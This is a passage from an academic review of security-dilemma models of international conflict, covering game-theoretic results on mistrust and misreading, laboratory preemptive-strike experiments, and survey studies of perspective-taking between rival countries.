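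Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model also assumes that the two leaders' costs are independent. They justify this by citing factors peculiar to one country or leader, such as the prestige of having the bomb, a constituency that needs appeasing, or access to leftover Soviet expertise. But some causes are shared. If a new technology makes weapons cheaper for both sides, a government tempted to arm should suspect that its rival is tempted too.

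Fear seems to spread whether the two sides are uncertain about unrelated costs or about the same facts. Morris and Shin's *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* treats the different arguments for a single outcome together, as results of differences between players. Baliga and Sjöström read that work as showing that a single outcome can come from a lot of uncertainty about unrelated costs or from a close link between what the two sides see. The benefits of talk seem to depend more on the kind of uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström found them when costs were unrelated, but Acharya and Ramsay often failed to find them when both sides were uncertain about the same facts.

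A common prior is a stronger assumption, because it requires both leaders to start with the same beliefs about how costs vary, and each to know that the other does. Real governments could hardly agree on this. The result depends on how many leaders have costs close to zero, which an intelligence service would find hardest to estimate. Governments also could not easily check whether the other side held the same beliefs.

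The false second-order belief of the basic game can therefore recur in a different form. Two leaders may both know that costs follow the squared formula, under which peace is possible, and still arm because each thinks the other believes that costs vary evenly from 0 to 8. A trusting leader who made the opposite mistake would be exposed to a rival who arms.

Finally, the models depend on people reasoning through a long chain, or acting as if they had, and fifteen steps is a lot for a cabinet. If leaders in the evenly spread population began by assuming that only committed aggressors arm, 8% of them would arm if they stopped at the fifth step and 32% if they stopped at the tenth. Stopping early protects them only because they started from a trusting assumption. Leaders who began by assuming that the rival would arm would need only one step to decide to arm as well, since every cost is below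 *d*.

Strzalecki proves a similar result for the e-mail game. If each general can reason only a limited number of steps and expects the other to reason less far, there is some number of messages after which they can attack together. The starting point matters here too, because the behaviour of the least sophisticated players largely determines what everyone else does. The result also requires that the proportion of players with unlimited reasoning not be too large.

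He also cites an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, in which people playing a variant of the game at first coordinated once they had received a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until they could no longer coordinate. They reached this point step by step through experience, without having to work out the whole chain in advance.

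## Models over time: misread actions and lasting conflict

Rivals usually act more than once, and each may misread what the other has done before it acts again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of imperfect information. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the rival wants or can do. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or about how much it now trusts the other side.

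Sparta and Athens illustrate mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding. Mistrust occurs if Sparta is unsure whether Athens wants to dominate the Peloponnese. Misperception occurs if Sparta takes a rash act by a junior Athenian commander for Athenian policy. Misunderstanding, a mistaken second-order belief, occurs if Athens builds ships that it regards as nothing new and assumes Sparta sees them the same way, when Sparta sees a threat. The one-shot games of the earlier sections include mistrust but no misread actions.

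### Taking turns

Suppose state A moves first and state B sees A's move before choosing its own. If A arms, B always notices. If A restrains, B misreads this as arming with probability π. The payoffs are those of the basic game, with *l* = 2 and *g* = 0.5.

If A arms, B arms too and A gets 0. If A restrains and B is a security-seeker, A gets 1 when B reads the move correctly and −2 when B misreads it and arms in reply. At a misreading rate of 5%, that averages 0.85. If B is a committed aggressor, A gets −2 for certain. Restraint is therefore worth the risk if the chance that B is an aggressor is below 0.85/2.85, or 30%. The general formula is:

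first mover's threshold = 1 / (1 + *l* / (1 − π(1 + *l*)))

The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for the risk-averse state of the basic game, which shrinks gains and magnifies losses.

| | Most mistrust a state can bear, average payoffs only | Most mistrust a risk-averse state can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 20% | 3.6% |
| A first, no misreading | 33% | 9.0% |
| A first, 5% misreading | 30% | 4.2% |
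| A first, 20% misreading | 17% | none |

The risk-neutral state does better taking turns than moving simultaneously as long as B misreads restraint less than one time in six, the break-even rate given by *g*/(1 + *l*). For the risk-averse state, the break-even rate is only about 5.6%. Above 9%, the risk-averse state arms even if it is certain that B is a security-seeker, because the danger of a mistaken reply is reason enough to arm.

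Because B will match any arming by A, *g* drops out of the formula. Taking turns also removes the self-fulfilling arms race of the basic game, since A can show restraint before B chooses. Only a security-seeker restrains in this model, so if B reads A's restraint correctly, it knows that A is harmless and restrains as well. If A's mistrust is below the first mover's threshold and misreading is below the break-even rate, there is no equilibrium in which everyone arms.

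B also has to decide how to respond to an alarming signal. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 5% chance that A is an aggressor, and the misreading rate is 5%. By Bayes' rule, B's estimate rises to 51% after it sees what looks like arming, and B arms. If the misreading rate were above 21%, B's estimate would stay under 20%, and B would not arm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit Fearon with the point that moderately accurate signals can be the worst, because they are accurate enough for B to act on but wrong often enough to do harm.

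### The same rivals, round after round

A and B now meet repeatedly, with A moving first in odd rounds and B in even rounds. Both are always security-seekers, but each initially sees a 5% chance that the other is not, and actions are misread 5% of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each side cares only about the current round and that the first mover never sees how the other replied.

In round 1, A restrains and B misreads it. Suppose both sides learn of the misreading, perhaps because B publishes what its sensors showed. B now thinks there is a 51% chance that A is an aggressor, so it arms in round 2. A expected this and knows that a frightened security-seeker would arm here just as an aggressor would, so it still sees a 5% chance that B is an aggressor. A restrains again in round 3, and B has a 95% chance of reading this correctly. If it does, it knows that A is a security-seeker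 and restrains when its turn to lead comes. If it does not, A tries again two rounds later. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security-seekers in this situation eventually settle on peace with probability 1, however unlucky their start.

If only B sees the signal, A sees B arm in round 2 and does not know why. B may be an aggressor, B may have misread round 1, or A may itself be misreading round 2. A therefore raises its estimate that B is an aggressor from 5% to 35%. This is above the first mover's threshold of 30%, so A arms in round 3. Either type of state would arm after what happened in round 2, so B learns nothing from this and its estimate stays at 51%. B arms in round 4, A arms in round 5, and the two peaceful states stay in conflict forever because of one misreading in round 1.

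This trap requires A's estimate after round 2 to exceed both thresholds, which here are 30% for taking turns and 20% for moving at once. The condition isn't met if the two sides trust each other enough at the start. If each had started with a 1% doubt, B's estimate after the misreading would have reached only 17%, and B would have kept restraining. Misreadings are more dangerous in this respect when they are rare, because a state that hardly ever gets false alarms has good reason to believe an alarm when it gets one.

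Private misreading is probably the more realistic case. A government seldom knows whether its rival sees its military budget as normal or provocative, or whether the rival blames a border skirmish on a rash lieutenant or a change of policy. Publishing inspection results can move a relationship toward the public case.

### Short memories and recurring conflict

In the third version of the game, each side is a line of leaders who serve briefly. Each leader knows only the other side's latest move, so a leader who inherits a conflict cannot tell how it began. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote the historian Richard English on Northern Ireland: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

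Here conflicts end and then start again. A misreading in round 1 leads to arming in rounds 2 and 3. The leader who opens round 4 knows that there have been three chances for an accident, so the present hostility is weaker evidence of an aggressor. The estimate comes to 27%, just under the threshold, and this leader restrains whatever the other side did last. The same thing happens every third round. Between these fresh starts, any misreading sets off a new conflict. (The regular timetable arises because leaders can count the rounds. In an earlier version of the model where they cannot, the cycles are irregular.)

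Colombia is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main example. Its Liberal and Conservative parties fought civil wars in 1851, 1854, 1859–63, 1876, 1884–85, 1895 and 1899–1902, with periods of peace between them. After four quieter decades, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off the worst of the wars. Conservatives interpreted the riots that followed as a Liberal move against them. The war led to a power-sharing agreement in 1957, arranged by hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez, which suggests that their attitudes didn't have to change first. The pattern fits the model, but repeated shifts in the parties' relative strength could also explain it, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention that Conservatives in the 1940s feared permanent exclusion from power.

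### How rare are tragic conflicts?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argues that tragic spirals, those between two security-seekers, are rare. In the model, each state receives a noisy report about the other's character before they choose. The reports are right more often than wrong, so most spirals involve at least one dangerous state. More accurate reports should make the share of tragic spirals even smaller.

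The games above allow a rough test of this. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of being a committed aggressor, and count a round as conflict if either side arms. The table gives the share of conflict that is tragic, first when A and B meet once and then in the long run when leaders have short memories.

| Misreading rate | Tragic share, one meeting | Rounds between fresh starts, short memory | Time two security-seekers spend in conflict, short memory | Tragic share, short memory |
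|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 3 | 9.7% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% | 12 | 6.3% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 112 | 5.4% | 34% |

In a single meeting, the tragic share falls almost in proportion to the misreading rate, as Kydd argues. With short memories, it levels off at about a third. As misreading becomes rarer, accidents become less common, but each one does more damage because leaders need far more rounds before they can believe that the conflict they inherited began by mistake. This is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's reply to Kydd, and it holds however small the misreading rate becomes.

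This reply depends on short memory, however. When both sides remember everything and misreadings are private, they fall into the permanent trap only if B misreads the opening move. If B reads it correctly, B knows that A is a security-seeker and can keep showing restraint until A learns the same about B. The chance of a trap therefore equals the misreading rate, and the long-run tragic share is the same as in a single meeting. So the dispute is partly about whether governments keep a full institutional memory or lose it as leaders change.

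Reducing mistrust prevents more conflict than reducing misreading. With short memories and almost no misreading, two security-seekers spend 5.4% of the time in conflict if they begin with a 5% doubt about each other, and 1% if they begin with a 1% doubt. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators and international organisations should try to reduce both mistrust and misreading, since better communication alone makes conflicts rarer but longer. There is little evidence on how often governments misread each other. Researchers have found that past violence lowers trust for a long time, for instance among African groups whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trade, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky can only speculate about what makes misreading more likely.

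### Building trust in small steps

A state that mistrusts its rival might begin by taking a small risk and seeing how the rival responds. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that this works as a signal only if trustworthy states are more willing to take the risk than untrustworthy ones.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents a two-round model in which the first round may matter less or more than the second. A security-seeker gets 2 from mutual restraint, 1 from arming alone, 0 if both arm and −1 from restraining alone. An aggressor gets 2 from arming alone and 1 from mutual restraint. Unlike the committed aggressors above, this one can hold back for a round to deceive its rival.

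Suppose that each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is a security-seeker. In a single meeting, a security-seeker would restrain itself only if that chance were at least one in two, so both sides would arm. With two rounds, an aggressor can either arm at once and exploit a trusting rival while the stakes are low, or pretend to be peaceful and exploit the rival in round 2. With these payoffs, pretending is worthwhile only if round 1 matters less than two-thirds as much as round 2. A security-seeker will risk restraint if round 1 matters no more than twice as much as round 2. Between those limits, security-seekers restrain themselves in round 1 and aggressors arm, so each side learns the other's type.

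Critics of the idea call this a Goldilocks problem. If the first step is too small, aggressors will fake it, and if it is too large, nobody will take it. Kydd replies that a suitable size always exists, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This is true in the model, but the range of suitable sizes gets very narrow when trust is low. If *t* is the chance that the rival is a security-seeker, and *t* is below a half, round 1 must be worth between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times as much as round 2. When *t* is 10%, that is between 20% and 25%. When *t* is 1%, it is between 2% and 2.04%. A government that chose 22% because it put *t* at 10% would be outside the range if the true figure were three points higher or lower. Kydd's historical example is Gorbachev, who took a series of steps to disengage from Europe, often unilaterally, that an expansionist leader would have avoided. Taking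 a series of steps of different sizes may be sensible when nobody can calculate the range.

In Acharya and Ramsay's model, cooperation fails even between states that are certain of each other's good character. This result is sometimes read as refuting Kydd, but as Yoder and Haynes point out, the states in the model can only use cheap talk, so it does not show that costly signals fail.

Kydd's states care about round 2, whereas Acemoglu and Wolitzky's care only about the present round, and the permanent trap depends on that short horizon. In the example, A believes in round 3 that there is a 35% chance that B is an aggressor. If A restrained anyway, it would lose about 0.15 on average in that round, but there would be a 62% chance that B was a security-seeker and read the move correctly, which would end the conflict. A state that valued the next round even a quarter as much as the present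 one would find this worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who leave the formal analysis for later, similarly suggest that a leader who looks further ahead, or whose gestures are hard to misread, may be able to break a trap. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the Springboks jersey at the 1995 Rugby World Cup, when many people still associated the team with apartheid. Patience might help less than the arithmetic suggests, though, because it also gives aggressors a reason to pretend to be security-seekers, which they never do in the trap model.

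Patience can also restrain states by making them fear the consequences of arming. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, turned Baliga and Sjöström's arms race into a repeated game, in which a state that builds a nuclear weapon risks provoking a rival that had no plans to build one. Fear of starting a race then offsets the fear of being left behind, and even aggressive states may hold back. Balsgaard offers this as an explanation of why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1945. A larger number of pacifist states, which never arm even if a rival does, makes cooperation less likely, because an aggressive state is more tempted to arm if its rival probably won't respond.

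### Private assurances and leaks

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds communication to the short-memory model. An older leader of one group meets a younger leader of the other. The older leader remembers only whether the other side was hostile last time, and may remember this wrongly. Before the two act, the older leader can pay to send a private assurance of peace. Aggressors sometimes send one too, so the message is only just persuasive.

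In equilibrium, leaders with an alarming memory sometimes make the sacrifice needed to send the message, so fewer conflicts begin. The sacrifice has to be large, because otherwise even a security-seeker who sends the message goes on to arm. Conflicts that do begin last just as long as they would without the message, because they end only when a young leader mistakes arming for restraint. At an error rate of 5%, that takes 20 rounds on average.

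This part of the argument seems to contain a mistake. For any given cost, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov set the probability that a peaceful rival responds with restraint at the level that makes a leader with an alarming memory indifferent between sending the message and staying silent. They assert that a leader with a reassuring memory would rather stay silent, but this leader thinks it more likely that the rival is a security-seeker who can be persuaded. By their own formula, the message is worth more to this leader, who should therefore send it. Until someone repairs this step, the claim that private assurances prevent conflicts is a plausible conjecture.

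Their result about leaks depends less on that step. If an assurance and what followed it may become public, there are two possible long-run outcomes. Once a success is publicly known, everyone expects peace and keeps it, whereas a publicly known failure leads everyone to expect conflict and to arm. These expectations are self-fulfilling, as they can be in any stag hunt where mistrust is low enough. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour private channels unless the public can be relied on to rally around a success and forgive a failure.

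This is compatible with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result that publicity ends conflicts, because different information becomes public. In their game, both sides learn that a peaceful move was misread, so neither needs to blame the other's character. A leaked failure shows only that someone offered peace and that conflict followed, which is also what an aggressor's trick would look like.

### Knowing what one is fighting for

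Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a different kind of uncertainty, where governments may not know how much winning a dispute would be worth to them. In their model, two sides escalate step by step until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a point that neither can foresee. The side that concedes gets 1, the winner gets 1 plus the value of winning, and both get 0 if disaster strikes.

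If both sides get a more accurate private estimate of what winning is worth to them, and the average estimate stays the same, peace becomes more likely and both sides are better off on average. When the value of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the chance that someone concedes before disaster is 29% if neither side knows its own value and 53% if each does. With values from 0 to 1, the figures are 80% and 87%. A side that learns winning is worth little to it gives up sooner, and one that learns it is worth a lot holds out longer. Because the first concession ends the crisis, the sides that give up sooner have more effect on the chance of peace.

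Higher stakes do the opposite, and can leave both sides worse off. Measures that only slow escalation toward disaster don't change the chance of peace, because both sides respond by escalating further. Sorokin and Winter suggest that this may be true of hotlines and buffer zones, unless they help in some other way.

The benefit is less certain when only one side learns more. If the two sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement for one still helps, but half as much as the same improvement for both. If one starts out better informed, a small improvement for only one side can make disaster more likely. In one example, a side that knows almost nothing about its own stakes faces a fully informed rival, and peace is nearly certain because the uninformed side gives up almost at once. Giving that side a little more information makes it hold out longer.

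This contest is also closer to chicken than to a stag hunt. A side that knew its rival would never give way would concede immediately, whereas a security-seeker in the basic game would arm. Each side learns only about itself, so the result doesn't support the idea that knowing a rival better makes a crisis safer. Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen examined that idea in a bargaining model where one state makes a demand with only a noisy signal of the other's willingness to fight. Complete information prevents war in their model, but improving a signal that remains imperfect can make war more likely.

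## Laboratory games and survey experiments

The models so far assume that a state with no wish to attack will do so if it is frightened enough. Historical cases are seldom a good test of this assumption, because a government that strikes first usually has several reasons. Experimenters can remove most motives other than fear by setting the payoffs so that an attacker can never end up with more money than peace would have brought, and explaining this to both players. They then observe who attacks.

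### Pressing the button first

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) built a game of this kind. Two players who know nothing about each other each start with 1,500 yen and see a button on a computer screen. If neither presses it within 60 seconds, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, costs the other player 1,000 yen and disables the other player's button, which leaves the attacker with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500.

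A player might attack out of fear or out of a spiteful wish to finish well ahead of the other. To separate the two motives, Simunovic and colleagues ran a second version in which only one player had a working button. Almost half of the players attacked when both could, compared with one of 26 when the other player could not attack.

Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, point out that these payoffs resemble a stag hunt. Suppose that when both players press, each is equally likely to be faster, so each gets 950 yen on average. Against an attacker, holding back then earns 450 yen less than pressing. Against a peaceful player, pressing earns 100 yen less than holding back. The trust threshold is therefore 100/550, or 18%.

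By that measure, the attackers were right to be afraid. If half of all opponents will attack, attacking earns 1,175 yen on average and holding back earns 1,000. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same work, calls restraint clearly the better choice and says players had no good reason to expect the other to want to attack. Restraint is better for two players who can count on each other, but players in that experiment faced random strangers and could not count on them.

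Only about 4% of players attacked a harmless opponent, far below the 18% threshold. If everyone had known this and expected the others to act on it, they could all have kept their 1,500 yen. Players seem to have feared that others would attack out of fear, although attack rates alone can't show what each player expected. The 4% figure is also uncertain because it comes from one attacker among 26 players. The true share could be as high as a fifth, which would justify attacking even without worrying about other players' fear. Some players may also enjoy the race to press first, which disappears when the opponent has no button.

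*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a repeat of the experiment with a milder attack and 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student began with 1,000 yen (about nine dollars at the time), and a victim lost 500 yen. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This time 19.3% pressed the button. The table compares these two experiments with the one-against-one games of Mifune and colleagues, with thresholds calculated as above.

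| Experiment | Neither attacks | Attacker gets | Victim gets | Trust threshold | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 42% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

In the Hokkaido experiment, the attackers' fear was mistaken, because at the observed rate of attack, holding back earned about 904 yen on average and attacking about 861. The same fear would have been justified in the first experiment. No participant played more than once for real money, so none could learn from repeated play whether their fear was justified.

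The thresholds don't closely match behaviour. Mifune's students attacked twice as often as the Hokkaido students, though they had less reason to. They stood to lose 80% of their money rather than half, and they had first gone through a rehearsal in which the other player pressed the button before they did. Either difference might have made the danger more vivid.

All three thresholds are below 50%. In that range, the theory of global games predicts that doubt will spread until everyone attacks, but in each experiment at least half the players held back. The theory doesn't strictly apply, since the players all saw the same payoffs, and people who play a game only once may also stop after a few steps of reasoning.

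### Groups and nations

If fear drives these attacks, players might attack outsiders more often because they fear them more. Simunovic and colleagues tested this with "minimal groups", which have no history and no reason to dislike each other. The attack rate was 32% against the other group and 29% against a player's own, a difference too small to mean much. The Hokkaido experiment sorted students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3% against both groups. With 176 students, that experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more.

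Mifune and colleagues instead varied the number of people on each side. They recruited 399 students and had individuals or groups of three play against individuals or groups of three. Each condition had 50 players or groups making a decision, and each group had five minutes to discuss it. They expected people to attack more often when facing a group. Their test statistics correspond to these attack rates:

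| Who decides | Against an individual | Against a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | 42% | 34% |
| A group of three | 72% | 44% |

Only groups facing a lone individual attacked more often than the others. Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a successful attack by an individual would cost a group 1,200 yen in all, while a successful attack by a group would cost an individual 400 yen. The other is that groups expected a lone player to strike first out of fear. If so, they were wrong, because individuals facing groups attacked 34% of the time, no more often than anyone else. That was below the 40% risk above which attacking was the better choice for a group, so the groups would have done slightly better by holding back.

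This would be a false second-order belief leading a stronger side to attack a weaker one, much like the worked example of the basic game. But Mifune and colleagues inferred the belief afterward to explain an unexpected result, and had not set out to measure it.

Real national rivalries seem to matter more than groups based on taste in painting. When college students in the United States (115), China (106) and Japan (99) played a version of the preemptive strike game, the Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. Players who already saw the other country as a competitor attacked more. In a follow-up, 127 American adults first watched CNN interviews about the economic ties between the United States and China. Those who saw the more positive interviews attacked Chinese players less often, but the interviews made no difference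 to attacks on Japanese players. The money at stake didn't depend on the other player's country, so the interviews seem to have changed what people expected or felt, though the sample was small.

### More rounds and more weapons

A one-shot game leaves no time for trust to grow. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, faced much lower earnings from then on and could not hit back. They ran four treatments to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. Their players were therefore wrong about each other's character, whereas players in the one-shot game may have correctly expected each other to be afraid.

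Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to a game of this type. Players could spend part of their earnings on arms each round, and the better-armed player could pay to strike. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made a strike less likely but did not necessarily prevent a costly arms race. Weapons deterred strikes better when neither player could see how many the other had. This suggests that openness does not always help, but in this game only the stronger side could strike, so a player who could see the balance knew when it was safe to attack.

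Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, gave players a "nuclear option" with a first-strike advantage in *Nuclear Proliferation and the Use of Nuclear Options* (2016). Two-player games were mostly peaceful, but players used the option much more readily in games with more than two players. It is hard to say why Quek's pairs were more peaceful than those in the first preemptive strike game, because the two designs differ in several ways. Still, the difference shows that the figure of one half is not a fixed feature of human behavior.

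Other experiments study prevention, where a side acts because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), Quek found that conflict became much more common when one side could not make a binding promise not to use its future strength. When power was shifting in this way, adding private information made no significant difference. In *Preventive Wars* (2022), by Abbink, Dong and Huang, a rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player could accept it or fight. Players fought less when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could commit to future offers, and when the two players could talk or play repeatedly. As in the basic theory, mistaken beliefs play little part in this kind of conflict.

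### Caution or expectation

In the basic game, risk aversion cut the trust threshold from 20% to 3.6%. With the payoffs used by Simunovic and colleagues, the same utility curve cuts it from 18% to about 7%.

That curve describes a very risk-averse player, who would pay about 240 yen to avoid a coin toss for 550. Few people are so cautious with such small sums. Small-stakes games can therefore show that people respond to fear, but are poorly suited to measuring how much aversion to a national catastrophe would add.

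Gender is the one personal difference that stands out in the Hokkaido data. Thirty of the 100 men attacked, compared with four of the 76 women. Women tend to take fewer risks than men in lottery experiments, so if risk aversion were behind the attacks, one would expect women to attack more often. This is weak evidence against risk aversion as the cause, because the experiment did not measure each student's attitude to risk, and men may have been keener on a contest of speed.

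Economists have studied the link between attitudes to risk and coordination more directly in other games. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) asked students to choose between a sure sum and an option that paid more, but only if enough others in their group also chose it. The students also chose between a sure sum and an ordinary lottery. Those who avoided risk in the lottery choices also tended to avoid the option that depended on other people.

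After allowing for attitudes to risk, Heinemann and colleagues estimated that most students were too pessimistic about success when it needed only a few people to take part, and too optimistic when it needed nearly everyone. Because they inferred these beliefs from the students' choices instead of asking for them, the experiment can't cleanly show whether belief or caution predicts behavior better. But it suggests that both matter and that measuring only one would mislead.

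*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), an earlier experiment by the same three economists, compared groups in which everyone saw the same payoffs with groups in which each person saw a slightly different estimate of them. Players in both conditions mostly settled on a cut-off and kept to it, and shared information moved them somewhat towards the outcome that was better for everyone. Small differences in information seem to do less harm among students than the theory predicts.

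Nir Halevy of Stanford Graduate School of Business argued in 2017 that preemptive strikes have more to do with a lack of hope than with fear. In his first study, more hopeful people were less likely to walk out of a relationship to avoid being left. The next two studies used the preemptive strike game and varied the risk of being attacked. Players attacked more when the risk was higher, and in the last study this was partly because they felt less hopeful. Hope may be close to a belief that the other side will hold back, in which case Halevy's results support the theory as much as they challenge it.

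Yoder and Haynes tested trust more directly in a laboratory experiment using their two-round reassurance game. People cooperated significantly less often than the model predicted, and reassurance depended heavily on the players' initial trust. Real people seem to need more encouragement than the rational states in Kydd's model.

It is harder to find out what people think others think of them. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) offers indirect evidence. In three experiments, players assigned a strong resolve were more willing to burn money to show it, but the receivers did not back down as the senders expected. The senders evidently overestimated how clear they had been. They were signaling resolve to fight, not peaceful intentions, but a government that makes a conciliatory gesture could easily make the same mistake.

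*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, collects evidence on a simpler version of the skill. In one task, a "director" tells a participant which objects to move in a grid, but the participant can see some objects that the director can't. Among American students, 65% moved a wrong object or had to ask for clarification, and Americans failed to allow fully for the director's view in 24% of trials. Only one Chinese student made such an error, on a single trial. But British and Taiwanese participants showed much the same biases in a similar experiment, so the cultural gap may depend on the task.

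Moving objects is a very different task from judging a rival's fears. In *Effort versus accuracy*, a survey experiment with 839 Americans, Landau-Wells studied how well people understand why others feel threatened. She notes that researchers have often studied the effects of trying to take another person's view but have rarely measured whether people succeed, so there is little evidence that trying harder makes them more accurate.

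### Seeing through the rival's eyes

*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes a growing number of writers who nonetheless think that leaders and publics would cooperate more if they tried to see the other side's perspective. If each side imagined how its own weapons looked from across the border, it might be slower to read the other side's weapons as a threat.

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people think as the theory describes, with each side acting for defensive reasons and failing to see how it looks to the other. They found that people in both countries do, and that the pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents. This difference is a little surprising because Chinese students had been better at taking another's view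 in the grid experiment.

They also asked some respondents to consider the other country's perspective. This shifted people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. They argue that considering the other side's perspective can backfire when people already feel that it threatens their identity or goals.

In a stag hunt, imagining the rival's view may also lead someone to arm, if they conclude that the rival is frightened and therefore likely to arm. The experiment does not test this. Perspective-taking would help most where one side overestimates the other's fear.

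*Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses data from surveys and experiments in the two countries, reports by contrast that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. Little of that effect came from changes in how people thought about the security dilemma, and nationalism was the more consistent predictor of hawkish views. The two findings are hard to reconcile without more detail on how each analysis grouped its respondents. If the effect depends on how threatened people feel beforehand, as Kertzer and his co-authors argue, the average across all respondents could be positive or negative.

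Other ways of softening people's views have done little better. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports surveys of Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Respondents were prompted to think about one of four factors that scholars believe ease the security dilemma: whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that both sides face the same problem. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat.

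Their result for the prompt about economic ties seems to conflict with the CNN experiment, where a more positive account of those ties did reduce attacks. But a few lines in a questionnaire may be a weaker stimulus than an expert on television, and Bell and Quek measured how threatened people felt, which may not predict whether they would attack. It would be premature to conclude from a survey prompt that decades of trade or an inspection regime would have no effect.

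Abbe concludes from the mixed results that imagining a rival's thoughts is no substitute for finding out what they are. She calls finding out "perspective seeking" and recommends that officials look for information that could disprove their assumptions. The games give some support to this advice, since a player who wrongly imagines a hostile opponent gets no correction until it is too late.

### From students to cabinets

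Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave political elites and members of the public the same treatment, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Many of the gaps in their attitudes come from elites' characteristics, such as age or education, and have little to do with expertise in foreign policy. This weakens part of the objection that students playing for a few dollars are not governments.

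Advisers do not reliably correct their leaders' mistakes either. In three large group experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. In another experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less in response to new information. A state may therefore find it harder to reassure a committee than a single leader. Real advisers also bring their own views. A study of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that conflictual choices became more likely as hawks dominated the debate.

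Most players who attacked in the preemptive strike games did so within the first second, having made up their minds beforehand. *Aggression, fast and slow*, which reports four studies with a related game, concluded that intuition favours defensive aggression, so people with time to reflect may be less aggressive. Kertzer and colleagues similarly found, in a time-pressure experiment and in the language of American officials during the Cold War, that careful thought tended towards diplomacy. A government deciding over several years whether to fund a weapon may therefore be less prone to preempt than these players, while one with minutes to interpret a radar screen may be more so.

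Bigger samples would help with some of the remaining doubts. Kashihara and Shimizu recruited 1,153 Japanese participants for a version of the game about feeling threatened by immigrants, more than six times as many as in the Hokkaido experiment. But more players can't make up for the missing stakes and history. Players don't risk losing an election for trusting the other side, and two strangers have no record of broken promises, no spies and no successor who might reverse their choice.

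The experimenter also tells both players the payoffs, so the experiment can test whether fear alone can cause an attack, and how often people with nothing to gain from aggression are aggressive anyway. But it leaves open whether a pair of real governments is playing a stag hunt at all. The British officer who wrote about Persian railways in 1903, for example, had not been told what Russia stood to gain if neither side built.

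## Computer simulations and war games

A laboratory experiment can't give its participants a nuclear arsenal or a rival that grows stronger every year, but computer simulations and role-play can represent both. The designer has to decide what the players want and what an attack does, and much of the result may follow from those decisions.

### A rival that is growing

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilisations in space that cannot talk to each other. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises along an S-shaped curve at a pace the other can only estimate. A higher level gives a civilisation a longer reach. An attack works only against a weaker target within reach, and destroys it completely. At each step, one civilisation, chosen at random, attacks, hides or does nothing. Hiding makes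 it look less advanced than it is.

A civilisation loses 1 unit of payoff if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, but a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1, which represents a moral reluctance to destroy others. Like the security-seeker in the basic game, a weakly universalist civilisation attacks only to remove a large enough danger. Ignoring any discount for the future, that means more than a 10% chance of being destroyed later.

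The civilisations also differ in how they reason about each other. At level 0, a civilisation acts at random. At level 1, it plans ahead but assumes its rival is at level 0. At level 2, it assumes its rival is at level 1 and also forms a view of what that rival believes.

In the most revealing test, the stronger civilisation thinks the weaker one may overtake it. The table shows how often the stronger civilisation attacks when it reasons at level 2. The ranges cover different assumptions about what it thinks the weaker civilisation expects.

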